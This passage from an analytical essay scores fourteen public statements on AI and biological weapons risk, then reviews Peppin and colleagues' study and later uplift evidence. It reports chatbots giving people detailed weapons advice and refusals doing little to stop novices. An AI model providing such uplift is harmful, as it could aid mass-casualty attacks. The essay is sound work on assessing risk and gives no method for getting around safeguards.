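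### All fourteen statements

| Statement | Actor | AI system | Agent class | Attack stage | Casualty scale | Baseline | Probability | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's Senate testimony, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| OpenAI's High threshold, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, May 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
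| California's SB 53, 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| US anthrax planning scenario | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| UK risk register, larger CBRN attack, 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| US material threat determination for plague | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Righetti's model, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
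| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Probability and date are missing most often, each from 9 of the 14 statements. Eight statements have no agent class narrower than biological or CBRN weapons. The attack stage scores best, partly because the rules give full marks to any completed attack.

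Statements of the same kind tend to omit the same details. The two company thresholds and the 2023 order define a dangerous level of model ability, and all three specify the AI system and the attack stage but not the probability or date. The three government planning documents (the anthrax scenario, the British register and the plague determination) don't specify the AI system or the baseline. None of the five official statements added here includes a probability or a number of deaths.

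No statement scores 2 on every dimension. Righetti's model comes closest, losing one point only because it estimates a chance per year but doesn't predict when AI will pass his two tests. His model and the survey are the only entries that score at least 1 on every dimension, which is unsurprising because both set out to produce a number.

The totals can mislead because a casualty figure and two vague hints both add 2 points, though the figure is more useful to someone checking a claim. Amodei's testimony and California's law both score 8, but the testimony specifies only one dimension and hints at six others, while the law specifies three and omits three.

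The score also depends heavily on which sentence is chosen. The AI Security Institute's sentence scores only 2, and the comparison behind it is less impressive than it sounds. The human experts scored 38% on the institute's biology questions, and their group could include people with several years in biosecurity policy instead of a doctorate. But the same document contains a much more specific finding. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. That claim would score 8: 2 each for the stage and the baseline, and 1 each for the actor, AI system, agent class and probability.

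### How to test the scores

The fourteen statements were chosen deliberately rather than at random, so the proportion that lack a date (9 of 14) is not an estimate of the proportion among public statements in general.

To test the scores themselves, two people could learn the rules on other statements and then score all 112 entries (14 statements on 8 dimensions) without conferring or seeing the table. They would agree on some entries by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two scorers, corrects for this:

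κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of entries the two scorers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. The table has 46 zeros, 31 ones and 35 twos. Two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree on about 34% of entries. If the real scorers agreed on 90 of the 112 entries (about 80%), kappa would be about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

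A weighted version of kappa would suit these scores better, because it counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. Calculating it for each dimension could show which rules need rewriting, although 14 entries would give only a rough figure. The scorers should also pick the sentences independently, because the choice mattered so much for the British institute. To learn about public statements in general, they would need a random sample from a defined list, such as everything that governments and major AI developers published on AI and biological weapons in one year.

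### Why a low score need not be a fault

The Bletchley Declaration has one of the two lowest scores. Its signatories, which included both the United States and China, wanted to start joint work on identifying risks, and naming the fields that worried them was enough for that. They would have found it much harder to agree on a death toll and a probability, and nobody had good figures for either.

A legal definition has to cover models and attackers that do not exist yet, so including a date would usually make it worse. A minimum probability could make it unworkable. If California's law applied only to attacks with at least a 1% chance, a developer could argue that its risk was 0.9%, and no regulator could prove otherwise.

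Following its warning, *America's AI Action Plan* would require institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces this funding requirement back through the May 2025 order on biological research to Executive Order 14110. Two administrations therefore chose much the same safeguard, although they described the threat differently. Screening can work against many kinds of actor and agent, so the case for it depends less on specifying either.

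The AI Security Institute's vague sentence is harder to excuse. Its phrase "PhD-level expertise in biology" suggests much more than a score on a set of questions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the document as an accessible summary of two years of testing, which has to leave things out, but the factsheet also promises a clear picture of what AI systems can and cannot do.

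A forecast without a date or a probability is a poor forecast. Other statements become a problem when people use them for purposes they were not written for, for example by quoting the Bletchley Declaration as evidence that an attack is likely.

### The review by Peppin and colleagues

The closest published review is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Aidan Peppin and colleagues posted in December 2024 and published in revised form at a conference in June 2025. As of October 2026, no later study appears to have scored public threat claims dimension by dimension. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers newer evidence but, like the earlier review, assesses evidence rather than the wording of claims.

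Peppin and colleagues asked whether the usual threat models were sound and whether researchers had robust ways to test them. They looked at the two threat models they considered most common in AI policy. In one, language models help people gather information and plan an attack. In the other, biological design tools help people create new or more dangerous agents. For each, they set out the supposed route to harm, summarised the research and judged what it supported. They did not score individual statements or describe how they searched for studies.

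For language models, they compared four studies in which people tried to get dangerous help from a chatbot:

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
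| Anthropic, 2024 | Not reported | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

They concluded that the chatbots and design tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk, and that much of the research was speculative or opaque. They warned against dismissing the danger, which could still arise later. They also stressed that information is only an early step, so future research should follow the whole chain from idea to release.

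The review's conclusion about chatbots was based on little evidence. The heading of its table of studies states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether that was true of Anthropic's study. Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models, so those reviewers were no more independent of the industry than OpenAI and Anthropic were in their own studies. Neither of the two threat models includes a death toll, a probability or a date, which are also missing from many of the statements scored above.

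### What later evidence has changed

The finding of no significant uplift is now out of date for work at a computer. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* points out that the review cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own assessments from 2024, and that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. Peppin and colleagues kept their overall conclusion in the final version, though they added some newer results, including OpenAI's statement that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

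The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents stronger evidence of uplift. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In a trial that Anthropic reported, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been representative, and they tested older models. Scale Labs, which took part in the computer-based study of novices described earlier, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks and that the models' refusals did little to stop them.

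*How to Solve AI Biosecurity* also quotes journalists from *The New York Times*, who concluded from transcripts that public chatbots had given people detailed advice about weapons. The transcripts show that safeguards can fail, but they don't measure uplift because they have no baseline. Peppin and colleagues found the same flaw in the 2023 student study.

Their argument that information is not enough has held up better. Active Site's laboratory trial supports it, at least for novices using the chatbots of mid-2025. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also starts from the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. Its participants, employees with no laboratory experience, attempted a harmless task with either an AI model or only the internet. However, Transformer reports that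 novices with AI help succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the AI Security Institute's internal studies, though that result alone does not show how many would have succeeded without AI.

The evidence on design tools has changed too. Peppin and colleagues thought the tools were too unreliable and had too little data to be very dangerous yet. Researchers have since used one to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. But it agrees with Peppin and colleagues that AI-generated designs often fail and need laboratory testing.

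Their advice to concentrate on models built or trained for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models, now looks weakest. They thought language models without specialised biological data or abilities were unlikely to pose a risk. But o3, the models in Anthropic's trial, and the models that led developers to add safeguards in 2025 were all general-purpose.
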